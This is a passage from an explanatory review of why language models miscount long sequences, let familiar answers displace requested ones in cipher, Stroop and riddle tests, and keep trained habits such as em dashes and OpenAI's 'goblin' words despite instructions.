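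A model's counting limit and its wrong answers are stable enough to identify it. Dai and Fan scanned eight Claude model names offered by a reseller and found the same limit and nearly the same answers under all of them. The reseller later confirmed that all eight names referred to the same model. A missing or limited procedure explains such systematic errors better than random inconsistency does, although individual replies near the limit vary.

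Models show a similar pattern when they count objects in pictures. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro counted dots reliably up to about 150 and tended to undercount beyond that. The estimate of 150 is very uncertain, but finding a similar limit with pictures suggests that the commas and letters in the text test aren't the whole cause.

### The wrong answers beyond the limit

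In the first version of the experiment, models that had lost count often jumped to round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far away. Wrong answers in other tasks also tend to be common numbers. Dai and Fan also found that 501 of 9,797 replies contained no valid single number. Some were blank, and others repeated the prompt or put the answer in computer code. The researchers suggested that losing count also weakened the model's control over the format of its reply.

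Many of these replies have a more ordinary explanation. In the larger study, 3,887 of 45,287 replies broke the format, and just over half of those ran out of tokens before giving an answer. The other invalid replies were still concentrated beyond the counting limit, including in models that weren't writing out reasoning, so the original suggestion may be partly right.

Some of the wrong numbers came from miscounting rather than guessing. In 32 of the 47 cases where Gemini 3.7 Flash went wrong beyond its limit, its answer was exactly 100 too low, so it had kept track of the ones and tens but lost a hundred. It made the same mistake when it had to write the number in words, giving "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items. When asked only for the last digit, it was right 233 times out of 240, on sequences of up to 479 items. Gemini reasons before it answers, so the slip may have occurred in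 its reasoning, but a model that was only estimating the length would not get the last digit right 97% of the time.

### Why a written tally doesn't help much

Dai and Fan compared 77 pairs, each consisting of the same model with written reasoning on and off. The median change in the counting limit was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair. Reasoning raised the limits of several DeepSeek models from 10–15 items to 70–85 when the token allowance was large enough, while two models lost more than a third of their range under the standard allowance.

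Models can number items to count them, but they have trouble keeping the numbers matched to the input in a long run of identical items. In "strawberry", a model can write "third letter, r" and check it against the word. In a sequence of 300 a's, item 147 looks the same as item 148, so a written tally doesn't show how much of the input the model has covered. The model can also copy the sequence and number the copy, but that count is right only if the copy is as long as the original, and models often make long copies too short or too long.

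Dai and Fan read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count. In about 250 of them, the model had counted its own output rather than the string. One model counted to 1,000, then wrote that this had been a simulation and that it still needed to count the actual string. In 434 traces, the final answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Correct answers didn't always follow from it either. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and wrote that it would settle on 198, which was correct. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the full text might look more coherent.

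Reasoning does help when a model can refer to each step. Dai and Fan gave three models long tasks in which every step was distinct: following a chain of links between words, updating a running total from a list of changes, and simulating a simple machine with four states. The table shows how many items or steps each model handled. A plus sign means the model hadn't reached its limit when the test ended.

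| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting identical items | 89 | 115 | 352 |
| Following a chain of links | 299 | 320+ | 320+ |
| Updating a running total | 320+ | 320+ | 276 |
| Simulating a four-state machine | 320+ | 320+ | 320+ |

Gemini already had a high counting limit, so its results don't show much. The other two models got at least two and a half times as far on the other tasks as on counting, though those tasks sound harder.

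The first version of the paper also argued that counting uses a general resource that other tasks share. GPT-5.4 mini had to count between 32 and 96 items while answering a question from a standard test. Reasoning and coding questions increased its counting errors more than irrelevant code of the same length did, and a second counting task interfered less.

Later tests weakened this argument. Dai and Fan ran five scans per condition on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the added tasks made no clear difference. But following a chain of links reduced Claude's limit by a third. For Gemini, the largest effect was a 19% reduction from a grid puzzle, which was hard to distinguish from the effect of extra text. Another task had appeared to cut the limits by 28% to 36% in single scans, but that effect disappeared in repeated scans.

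### What happens to the count inside the network

Dai and Fan examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, as it counted. The model made its first error at 27 items and then often answered 60, or 100 for longer sequences. While it was still counting correctly, they found a direction in its internal vectors along which the values rose steadily with the count. This pattern broke down at about the length where the model began to miscount.

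To find out whether the model used this information, they applied activation patching, which means running the model on one input, saving its internal vectors, and inserting them into a run on a different input. If the answer changes to match the first input, the inserted vectors carried relevant information. Here the vectors came from sequences of 1 to 26 items and the second input had 10, so the program stretched or compressed the saved series to fit 10 positions.

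Replacing the vectors at the item positions around layer 31 of 62 strongly affected the answer. Replacing only the vector at the last position before the answer had a strong effect much later, around layer 51. The model apparently builds up the count across the items and then moves it to the position where it produces the answer. In 40 trials beyond the limit, Dai and Fan shifted the final vector to the value the correct count should have produced, but this did not reliably restore the right answer.

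The revised study looked inside six open models and found a similar route. In three of them, replacing the internal vectors for the last 8 to 12 items could make the model continue from a different count. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss continued from exactly the intended count in 10 of 13 tests, but the other two models did so in fewer than half.

Past the limit, the early layers still contained a weak signal that rose with the true count, but in the last layer the signal fell as the count rose. The probes did not find the exact count in any layer tested. For short lists of 3 to 15 items, however, Ait Hou and colleagues found that a probe could usually recover the right number even when the model answered wrongly. The model therefore seems to fail on short lists when it turns a good internal count into a reply. On long sequences the internal count itself has become inexact, and there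 is no sign that the model has the right answer and withholds it.

### Why totals are difficult for attention

Attention computes averages, which don't show how many items were averaged. The sequences "ab" and "abab" are both half a's, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gets the same result from each. As in copying, a marker at the start of the text can reveal something about the total, but the signal that separates one count from the next is about a hundred times weaker when there are ten times as many items.

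In 2024, Barbero and colleagues connected this loss of information to errors in both counting and copying.

Yehudai and colleagues identified another limit in the same year, which depends on the size of a model's vectors. If each kind of token has its own direction in the network, an average over the text contains the share of each kind, and multiplying a share by the length of the text gives a count. This works if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are kinds of token. With more kinds than dimensions, the directions overlap and the counts interfere with one another.

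This is the theory behind the third explanation that Xu and Ma rejected. But their words contained at most about a dozen different letters, while the vectors in a model such as Llama 3 have thousands of dimensions. Their test therefore rules out the number of different letters as the cause of ordinary spelling errors, but it barely tests the theorem. The theorem also doesn't explain the failure on identical items, since "a, a, a" contains only two kinds of token.

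Repetition can't be the only problem. When Dai and Fan scattered the items to be counted among other items, the six open models they tested answered correctly only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts the models had handled easily in uniform sequences. Mixed sequences contain fewer long repeats, so they should have been easier if repetition were the main cause.

Chang and Bisk argued in 2024 that transformers also need suitable positional encoding, the built-in way they handle position, to count beyond the lengths they trained on. Other theoretical work shows that a transformer can compute much more when it writes out intermediate steps than when it answers immediately. None of these results predicts that one model will stop at 50 items and another at 600.

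### A kind of counting that models do well

During pretraining, a model rarely has to count 300 identical letters, but it often has to predict where a line ends, because many emails, source code files and old documents have a fixed maximum line width. To predict the next line break, the model has to estimate how many characters are already on the line, how many the line can hold, and how long the next word is.

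In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

They traced the process through the network:

1. Each token's initial vector contains information about its length in characters. The model has therefore learned something about the contents of its tokens that tokenization hides.
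2. Several attention heads use the previous line break as a landmark. Near the start of a line, a head attends only to the line break, and further along it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Different heads make this change at different distances, so together they indicate how many tokens are on the line.
3. The heads convert tokens into characters by assuming about four characters per token and correcting for unusually short or long ones. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.
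4. Other heads compare the estimate with the width of earlier lines, and respond when little space remains.
5. Late in the network, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word and decides whether to break the line.

The heads measure distance from a landmark, so they don't have to recover a large total from an average. The count also restarts with every line and rarely exceeds 150.

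The count is approximate. When Gurnee and colleagues used probes to read it from an early layer, the typical error was about five characters. That is usually close enough to place a line break, but it would fail Dai and Fan's test almost every time. The internal units that respond to the count also cover wider ranges as the numbers grow, as in animal brains, which represent larger quantities less precisely.

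A false landmark can also disrupt the count. In listings of code changes, "@@" sometimes marks a point from which to measure a line. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. Some of the heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model stopped predicting the next line break correctly. Most other pairs of characters had a much smaller effect.

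It isn't clear how far this result extends. Bassi and Tomar's *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for similar structures in three small open models, using tasks such as tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. It found neat, count-like curves when a single token was enough to determine the quantity. When a model had to combine information from several positions, the structures were more complicated or incoherent. Tracking line length requires combining positions, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may have developed an unusually good mechanism for a very common task.

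### Does a counting limit show that models don't follow rules?

Dai and Fan originally concluded that models only appear to follow the rule "add one for each a". On this view, a model moves through a limited series of learned internal states, much as a person counts on fingers, and guesses once it runs out of them. In the revised paper, they drop this conclusion and instead hypothesize that counting measures an ability to keep an unwritten summary of everything so far, which they call task modeling.

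The strongest evidence for the original conclusion is that a model's counting limit depends on the symbols used. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). A rule that applied to any symbol shouldn't produce such a gap. But across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in limits and the choice of symbols for only 6%, so some of each model's counting ability seems to carry over from one symbol to another.

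A system could follow the right rule and still have too little memory to apply it indefinitely, so a limit alone doesn't settle the question. The other tasks in the table also require following rules, and GPT-5.6 Terra simulated the four-state machine with 97% accuracy over sequences of up to 320 steps, which would be hard to reconcile with a general inability to follow rules. The models can't reliably apply a rule many times when nothing in the text shows how far they have got.

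The limit also varies between models, and it hasn't risen steadily. The median was 35 items for four models released in 2023, 27 for those from 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. Over the same period, the amount of text that models could accept grew about 80-fold. The limit can also fall between versions of the same model. With reasoning off, it was 618 for Claude Opus 4.6, 133 for Opus 4.8 and 179 for Opus 5. Opus's scores on a test of abstract grid puzzles rose between 4.6 and 4.8, so the drop doesn't reflect a general decline. Perhaps training doesn't reward this kind of counting, and the ability rises or falls as a side effect of other changes.

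A model's counting limit might still indicate how well it handles longer work. Dai and Fan compared the limits with results from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Models with higher counting limits tended to manage longer tasks, even after adjusting for general ability, with a correlation of 0.74. But the result comes from only 24 models and a search through 66 benchmarks. The correlation remained significant after correcting for the size of the search, but it doesn't show that better counting would make an agent more reliable.

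Comparisons with people depend on what the person is allowed to do. Dai and Fan note that a person with a pencil can count without limit, which is true because the person can cross off each item. A model can't mark its input, and numbering the items for it would change the task, since it could then read the answer from the last number. A closer comparison would be a person counting 300 identical letters on a page without touching the page. Many people would probably lose their place, and we wouldn't usually conclude that they didn't understand how to add one.

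## When a likely answer displaces the requested one

In some failures, the right answer is in the prompt, but the model replaces it with something more common. A model asked to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "recieved" may write "received" instead. The sentence is short and hardly repetitive, so the copying and counting limits that make a model lose count of 300 identical letters don't explain the error. A better explanation is that training has made the usual spelling so probable that the instruction doesn't outweigh it.

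### Prior odds and the weight of an instruction

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, makes this idea precise. For two possible outputs, A and B:

posterior odds of A over B = prior odds of A over B × weight of the instruction

The prior odds are how many times more probable A is than B before the model takes the instruction into account, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterward. The weight of the instruction is how many times more likely this exact prompt would be if A were the right output than if B were.

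Suppose, using invented numbers, that "received" is 1,000 times more probable than "recieved" in this sentence, and that the request for an exact copy favours the misspelling by 100 to 1. The posterior odds are 1,000 × 1/100, or 10 to 1, in favour of "received". The model then corrects the word every time at temperature zero, and keeps the misspelling about once in eleven tries with random sampling.

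In this example, the instruction raises the chance of the misspelling from about 0.1% to 9%, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the instruction had no effect. If the user also tells the model to keep all errors, and this multiplies the odds by another 100, they become 10 to 1 in favour of the misspelling. But in a passage with ten such words, the model would still have only a 39% chance of keeping all ten misspellings, if the model's errors were independent.

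A network's final scores have a similar structure to this calculation, though the network doesn't literally carry it out. The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the odds between them, so multiplying odds corresponds to adding scores. In the illustration, the prior adds 6.9 in favour of "received" and the instruction subtracts 4.6, which leaves 2.3.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses log-probabilities to measure how much a word's usual meaning interferes with a new definition in the prompt. A glossary that defined "hot" as "cold" would create such a conflict. Across 11 models, interference averaged 1.16 when the new meaning was the opposite of the old one and 3.97 when it was arbitrary. If the logarithms are natural, those are factors of about 3 and 53. Interference was higher when the definition was presented as a rule in a game (3.15) than when it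 appeared in a technical document (1.75), so an instruction's effect depends partly on how it is phrased. Instruction training made little difference to the average interference in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

When a simple task has only one correct output, the prior should make no difference, because the instruction should rule out every other output, however high its prior probability. The prior matters when the model's estimate of what the instruction requires is imprecise, because several outputs then seem possible and the more common ones have an advantage.

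### Tests with probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived this argument from how language models are trained. (Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it.) They call their approach teleological because it starts from the problem the model was trained to solve, although this doesn't show whether prediction is the model's own goal.

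The argument led to three predictions. Models should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. They should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, because practice makes their estimates more precise. The probability of the input should matter less, since networks usually handle unfamiliar inputs well if they resemble familiar ones.

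The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), tests the predictions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, with 11 tasks and the temperature at zero. Several of the tasks are trivially specified:

- **Shift ciphers.** The model decodes a message by moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The usual version moves letters 13 places, and puzzle forums use it to hide spoilers.
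- **Article swapping.** The model swaps each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, so that "In box the I saw key a" becomes "In the box I saw a key".
- **Reversal.** The model writes a list of words in reverse order.
- **Counting.** The model says how many words or letters a list contains.

To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues used an older model, GPT-2, to sort possible answers into more and less likely ones. An improbable answer might be "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The rule for finding it is the same as for an ordinary sentence. GPT-4's accuracy was very different:

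| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the 13-place cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping articles | 83% | 2% |

The effect was statistically clear in nearly every combination of model and task. One exception was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, which it never decoded correctly.

These gaps don't quite show that likely answers displace correct ones, because a prior can also widen a gap by helping the model get probable answers right. Someone decoding a cipher by hand can similarly use the sense of a sentence to correct a letter they got wrong, but not when the message is nonsense.

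The wrong answers give stronger evidence. McCoy and colleagues replaced one word in ordinary sentences with a less likely but still grammatical one, then encoded the sentences with a cipher. One message said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". The cipher writes the t in "chanted" as g and the g in "changed" as t, so only "chanted" matches the encoded text. On such sentences, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more familiar version more often than the correct one.

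Even when an improbable correct answer contained no familiar sentence, the model sometimes produced something closer to ordinary English. In one article-swapping example, the correct answer began "It few with it to lying", but GPT-4's began "It flew with a few kinds".

The results on rare tasks also fit the predictions. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places appear over 100 times more often in internet text than ciphers that shift by 12, though neither is harder to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded one message with a 13-place shift as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same message was encoded with a 12-place shift, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This answer is fluent but almost unrelated to the input, as we would expect if the model could extract very little from the cipher and filled in the rest with likely text.

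GPT-4 was also more accurate at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, an obscure formula. Given 328, it correctly answered 622.4 with the first formula but answered 457.6 with the second, where the correct answer is 490.2.

In the counting test, models were often most accurate when the true total was a multiple of ten. Given 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30. Round numbers are common in text, and models also tend to guess them when they lose count of a long sequence. For four of the five models, accuracy tracked the frequency of the number more closely than its size, which matters because small numbers are also common and short lists are easier to count. For GPT-4, the correlations were 0.84 for frequency and 0.70 for size.

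The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks, again as predicted. The exception was recalling a public figure's birthday from their name, which a model can do only if it learned the birthday in training.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. Their simple prompts are enough to compare two conditions but don't show the best the models could do. They left the effects of instruction training for later work.

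### What reasoning changes

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave it many of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did much better than the earlier models, particularly on rare tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

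At first, o1 seemed to do about equally well on common and rare tasks, but it scored close to 100% on many of them, which could have hidden a difference. The team therefore made two of the tasks harder. When the words to be sorted all began with the letter i, o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. In the other task, it decoded 12-place and 13-place shift ciphers equally well when the message was a likely sentence, but did worse with the 12-place shift when the message was less likely.

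When forming acronyms, o1 was 100% accurate with the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with the second letters, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens when the answer was improbable. In terms of the formula, reasoning seems to let the model determine more precisely what the instruction requires, which can reduce the prior's influence without weakening the prior itself.

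McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probability could still affect a reasoning model. The model writes its reasoning by predicting tokens, so a likely but wrong token can enter at any step. And if it compares several lines of reasoning, it may prefer one because its conclusion sounds plausible. Running a program would avoid both problems, since a program that shifts letters doesn't use the probability of the sentence.

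Later researchers have built on the cipher tests. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) varies the size of the shift and uses both English words and nonsense, because the decoding steps are always the same. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses ciphers to measure the prior directly. It gives Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random lowercase letters and asks which shift produced them. Random letters contain no hidden message, so all 26 possible shifts, including zero, are equally plausible. The evidence then has a weight of 1, and any consistent preference for one shift must come from the model.

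### When larger models did worse

If strong expectations cause errors, larger models won't always do better, because they have usually memorized more text. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) describes 11 tasks, collected through a public contest, on which larger language models do worse. The paper identifies four causes, including a tendency to repeat memorized sequences rather than follow the instructions in the prompt.

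Two of the tasks tested this directly. One asked models to repeat text containing errors, and the other asked them to give familiar sayings new endings. For example, a prompt might request a sentence ending in "soup" and then begin "Too many cooks spoil the". Among 2022 models, the larger ones tended to do worse on both tasks because they more often supplied the standard text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of the explanation: a larger model can become more confident in a wrong answer that is more probable than the right one. But a larger model should also follow instructions better, so the outcome depends on which effect grows faster. The following numbers are invented to show how accuracy could fall and then recover:

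| Model | Prior odds for the familiar ending | Weight of the instruction against it | Chance of the requested ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 to 1 | 50 | 33% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 1 | 500 | 5% |
| Large | 100,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 | 91% |

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the contest's eleven tasks. On six of them, performance fell with model size and then rose again. When the prompt included one worked example, every task became either U-shaped or flat. Adding intermediate reasoning made performance rise with size throughout on many of the U-shaped tasks.

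This fits the formula, since an example that keeps an error makes it clearer that the user wants errors kept. But someone has to write a suitable example for each task, and examples can mislead. Another task in the contest was to judge whether a bet had been worth taking, given the odds. In all the worked examples, the good bets had won and the bad ones had lost. A model could match every example just by checking whether the person won, and would then misjudge a good bet that lost. That error comes from the evidence in the prompt and doesn't require a strong prior, so if accuracy drops as models get larger, that doesn't by itself show that memorized text is the cause.

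### Naming the colour of a word

Psychologists have studied a similar conflict in people since the 1930s. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "BLUE" printed in red and has to name the colour of the ink. People are so practised at reading that the word interferes with naming the colour. They usually answer correctly, but more slowly than when the word and colour match.

In June 2026, news outlets reported that leading AI models had failed this test. The paper they covered, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025), first appeared in March 2025 and later in the journal PNAS Nexus. Its main experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were already old when the news reports came out.

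Patel and colleagues showed the models images of up to 40 words and asked them either to read the words or to name their colours. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes the five conditions: colour names in matching colours, colour names in mismatched colours, a mixture of the two, neutral office-related words, and strings of X's.

TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with five mismatched words, 57% with 10, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay around 95% accurate even in tests that last up to an hour.

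Dolan gives lower figures of 1% for GPT-4o with 20 or 40 words and 10% for Claude with 40 words. These probably come from the mixed lists, since *AI fails classic attention test* in PNAS Nexus reports near-zero accuracy for the mismatched words in those lists.

The X's are the most useful comparison because both models named their colours almost perfectly, so they could recognize the colours and work through a long list. They also read the words almost perfectly. They made errors when a meaningful word competed with the colour, and those errors were systematic. A model that had lost its place in the list would sometimes name the right colour by luck, whereas one that read out every mismatched word would score zero.

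A strong prior for reading doesn't immediately explain why longer lists are worse. The mistakes may build on each other. Once the model has read a few words instead of naming their colours, its reply looks more like a reading exercise, and the next word on the list becomes the likely continuation. This could also explain why mixed lists are harder. When word and colour match, the correct reply is the same for both tasks, so it doesn't show which task the model is supposed to be doing. Patel and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

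Patel and colleagues favour a different explanation, that transformers have no dedicated mechanism for what psychologists call executive control, the ability people have to keep a goal in force and suppress a competing response. They argue that attention can only make the automatic response less likely. They also report a single conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given an image of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours and no instructions, identified it as a Stroop test but still got three of the colours wrong.

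Critics on Reddit objected that the models were out of date. The team had also run a smaller test in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvement. With reasoning on, GPT-5 could write a program to do the task and then made no mistakes. Patel told Dolan that this defeats the purpose, as it would if a person blurred their vision to avoid reading the words. His objection is reasonable if the aim is to study how the network handles a conflict, but the program works well for someone who just needs the colours.

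The evidence that transformers have a fundamental limitation is weaker. Patel himself said the team wasn't claiming that language models can't do the task, and that more training data could probably make them reliable on longer lists. *CogBattery* (2026) also found that model size had a large effect. It gave many models a text version of the Stroop task, so vision wasn't a factor. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they didn't, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of the mismatched trials, compared with 4.2% for people.

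On average, the models' accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points more than people's did. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference was only 8.9 points, and it appeared in just four of the nine. All of these models are transformers, so the architecture alone can't account for the failure. On a test of holding back a response, none of the nine larger models responded when it shouldn't have, whereas people did so 21.4% of the time.

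### Familiar puzzles with a changed detail

In a traditional riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no puzzle, because Monday is three days after Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used 30 pairs like this to test whether models would still answer as if there were a trick after it had been removed.

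Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each riddle ten times. They solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. By contrast, a hundred people solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. Inventing a clever interpretation that the question didn't need caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles.

All nine models did worse on the altered versions, though by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the least and usually switched to a literal answer when it should have, so the failure isn't inevitable in a leading model. None of the models could reason at length before answering, which may have made a considerable difference.

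To check whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked for the rest. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is some of the best evidence that a prior contributes to these failures, because general ability should help with both versions.

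The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because most participants had no memorized answer to overcome. Participants already knew the riddle in only eight of 600 trials, and the researchers excluded those answers. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say "the horse" before noticing that the day had changed.

Some altered riddles have more than one defensible answer. The researchers planned to accept only the literal solution, but in the main results they also accepted a clever one if it made logical sense. The models still did much worse on the altered versions.

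A change in accuracy after a small edit isn't always evidence that a familiar answer displaced the requested one. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, since Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 was almost always right with one choice of small numbers and almost always wrong with another, over 60 tries each.

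The models had no trouble with related questions, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models could do the individual steps but didn't reliably recognize the same problem when the numbers changed. Reasoning models such as o1-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better on average but also varied a lot. A preference for certain numbers could be part of the cause. Showing this would require finding that the wrong answers lean towards numbers the model tends to produce anyway, as the decoded ciphers leaned towards familiar sentences.

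A less formal example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 feet away. Walking is the usual advice for such a short trip, but the car has to be at the car wash. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks reports that GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, with reasoning off. The four versions could share a very strong prior for that reply, or the four names could have led to the same underlying model, as the eight Claude names did in Dai and Fan's counting tests.

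### Could the model be guessing what the user wants?

A person retyping a letter for someone else would probably correct "recieved" without asking, and the sender would probably be glad. A model that does the same may be making a sensible guess. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, allows for this. It says that models should serve what people value and that instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. So a request to "repeat this sentence" might allow a small correction, while a request to repeat it "exactly, including any errors" would not.

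The formula can't separate the two explanations. If people in the training data usually wanted their typos fixed, that fact is already part of the model's prior. What does separate them is how the model responds to better information about the user's wishes. A few changes to the test would help:

| Change to the test | If the model is guessing what the user wants | If a prior is overriding the request |
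|---|---|---|
| Order it to keep every error | Corrections stop | Corrections become rarer but continue, mainly where the usual form is much more common |
| Explain why the errors matter, for example because the text is evidence in a court case | Corrections stop, even without an order | Corrections continue |
| Use a word that is correct but unexpected | The model keeps the word, as there is nothing to fix | The model still substitutes the expected word |

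The first test can mislead, because a strong enough instruction would also override a prior. Either explanation could be right if the corrections stop, but if they continue, it is much less plausible that the model is guessing what the user wants.

The decoded ciphers come close to the third test. "Chanted" is a correctly spelled word in a grammatical sentence, and someone who wants a message decoded doesn't want a different message. The same goes for the 12-place cipher that a model decoded as a sentence about the apocalypse. Helpful correction is therefore not a believable explanation for the older models' errors in those experiments.

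Wording matters more in the Stroop tests. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) deliberately asked an ambiguous question, "What color is the word in this image?" If the word "BLUE" is printed in red, "blue" isn't unreasonable. Models often gave the written colour, and some gave both. The researchers then tried two wordings on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct. The amount of interference depended on how specific the question was, but some remained with both wordings. Some of the errors in tests like this are therefore probably misunderstandings, and a score from a single vague question will exaggerate the effect of the prior.

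*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) removes most of the ambiguity by telling 13 open models to name the ink colours, adding "Do not read what the words say", and specifying the order of the two answers. Given these instructions, a model that reports the written word can hardly be following a reasonable interpretation of the request.

The altered riddles are harder to judge. The researchers asked for one definitive answer, but the riddles still ended with a question such as "How is that possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. A model might reasonably infer that the user wants a clever solution. But people saw the same wording and usually gave the literal answer. That inference also wouldn't explain why models did worse on an altered riddle when they had memorized the original, since the wording suggests a trick either way.

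## Trained habits that override an instruction

Until November 2025, ChatGPT often kept using em dashes after users told it to stop. The instruction should be easy to follow, since commas, colons and full stops can replace them and a program can check the result. A likely cause is post-training, which can reward a way of writing so consistently that it appears even when the user has forbidden it. Losing count can't explain the failure, and neither can the pull of one familiar sentence.

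### How a reward turns into a habit

In reward training, the model typically writes several answers to the same request, and a program scores them. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. The score applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which words raised it. If answers containing a certain word happen to score slightly higher on average, the word becomes more common, even if nobody meant to encourage it.

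OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A few months later, with GPT-5.4, OpenAI noticed that "goblin" appeared mostly in replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

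OpenAI then compared training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the creature words became more common with the prompt, their use without it rose by nearly the same proportion. The same network weights produce the text in both cases, so a change that training makes in one setting can carry over to others. Developers also reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later training, which can strengthen the effect. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

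OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its coding tool, to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures (Roth, The Verge). The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't change the weights that produce it. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creature references.

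### Why one sentence may not undo it

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the em dash fix in a post on X. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* explains that ChatGPT now follows a rule against em dashes if users put it in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) quotes the post, in which Altman called the change a "small but happy win" but didn't say how OpenAI did it.

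Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI only let each user forbid em dashes and didn't make them less common by default, and took this as a sign that language models are largely black boxes, even to their developers. That doesn't quite follow, since plenty of people like em dashes and OpenAI may not have wanted to remove them for everyone. Before the fix, the model used em dashes even when clearly told not to, which is better evidence of limited control. The goblins are stronger evidence still, because OpenAI needed months to find the cause despite having access to all the training data.

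None of these reports traces models' use of em dashes to a particular reward. Em dashes are common in edited prose, so pretraining may be partly responsible.

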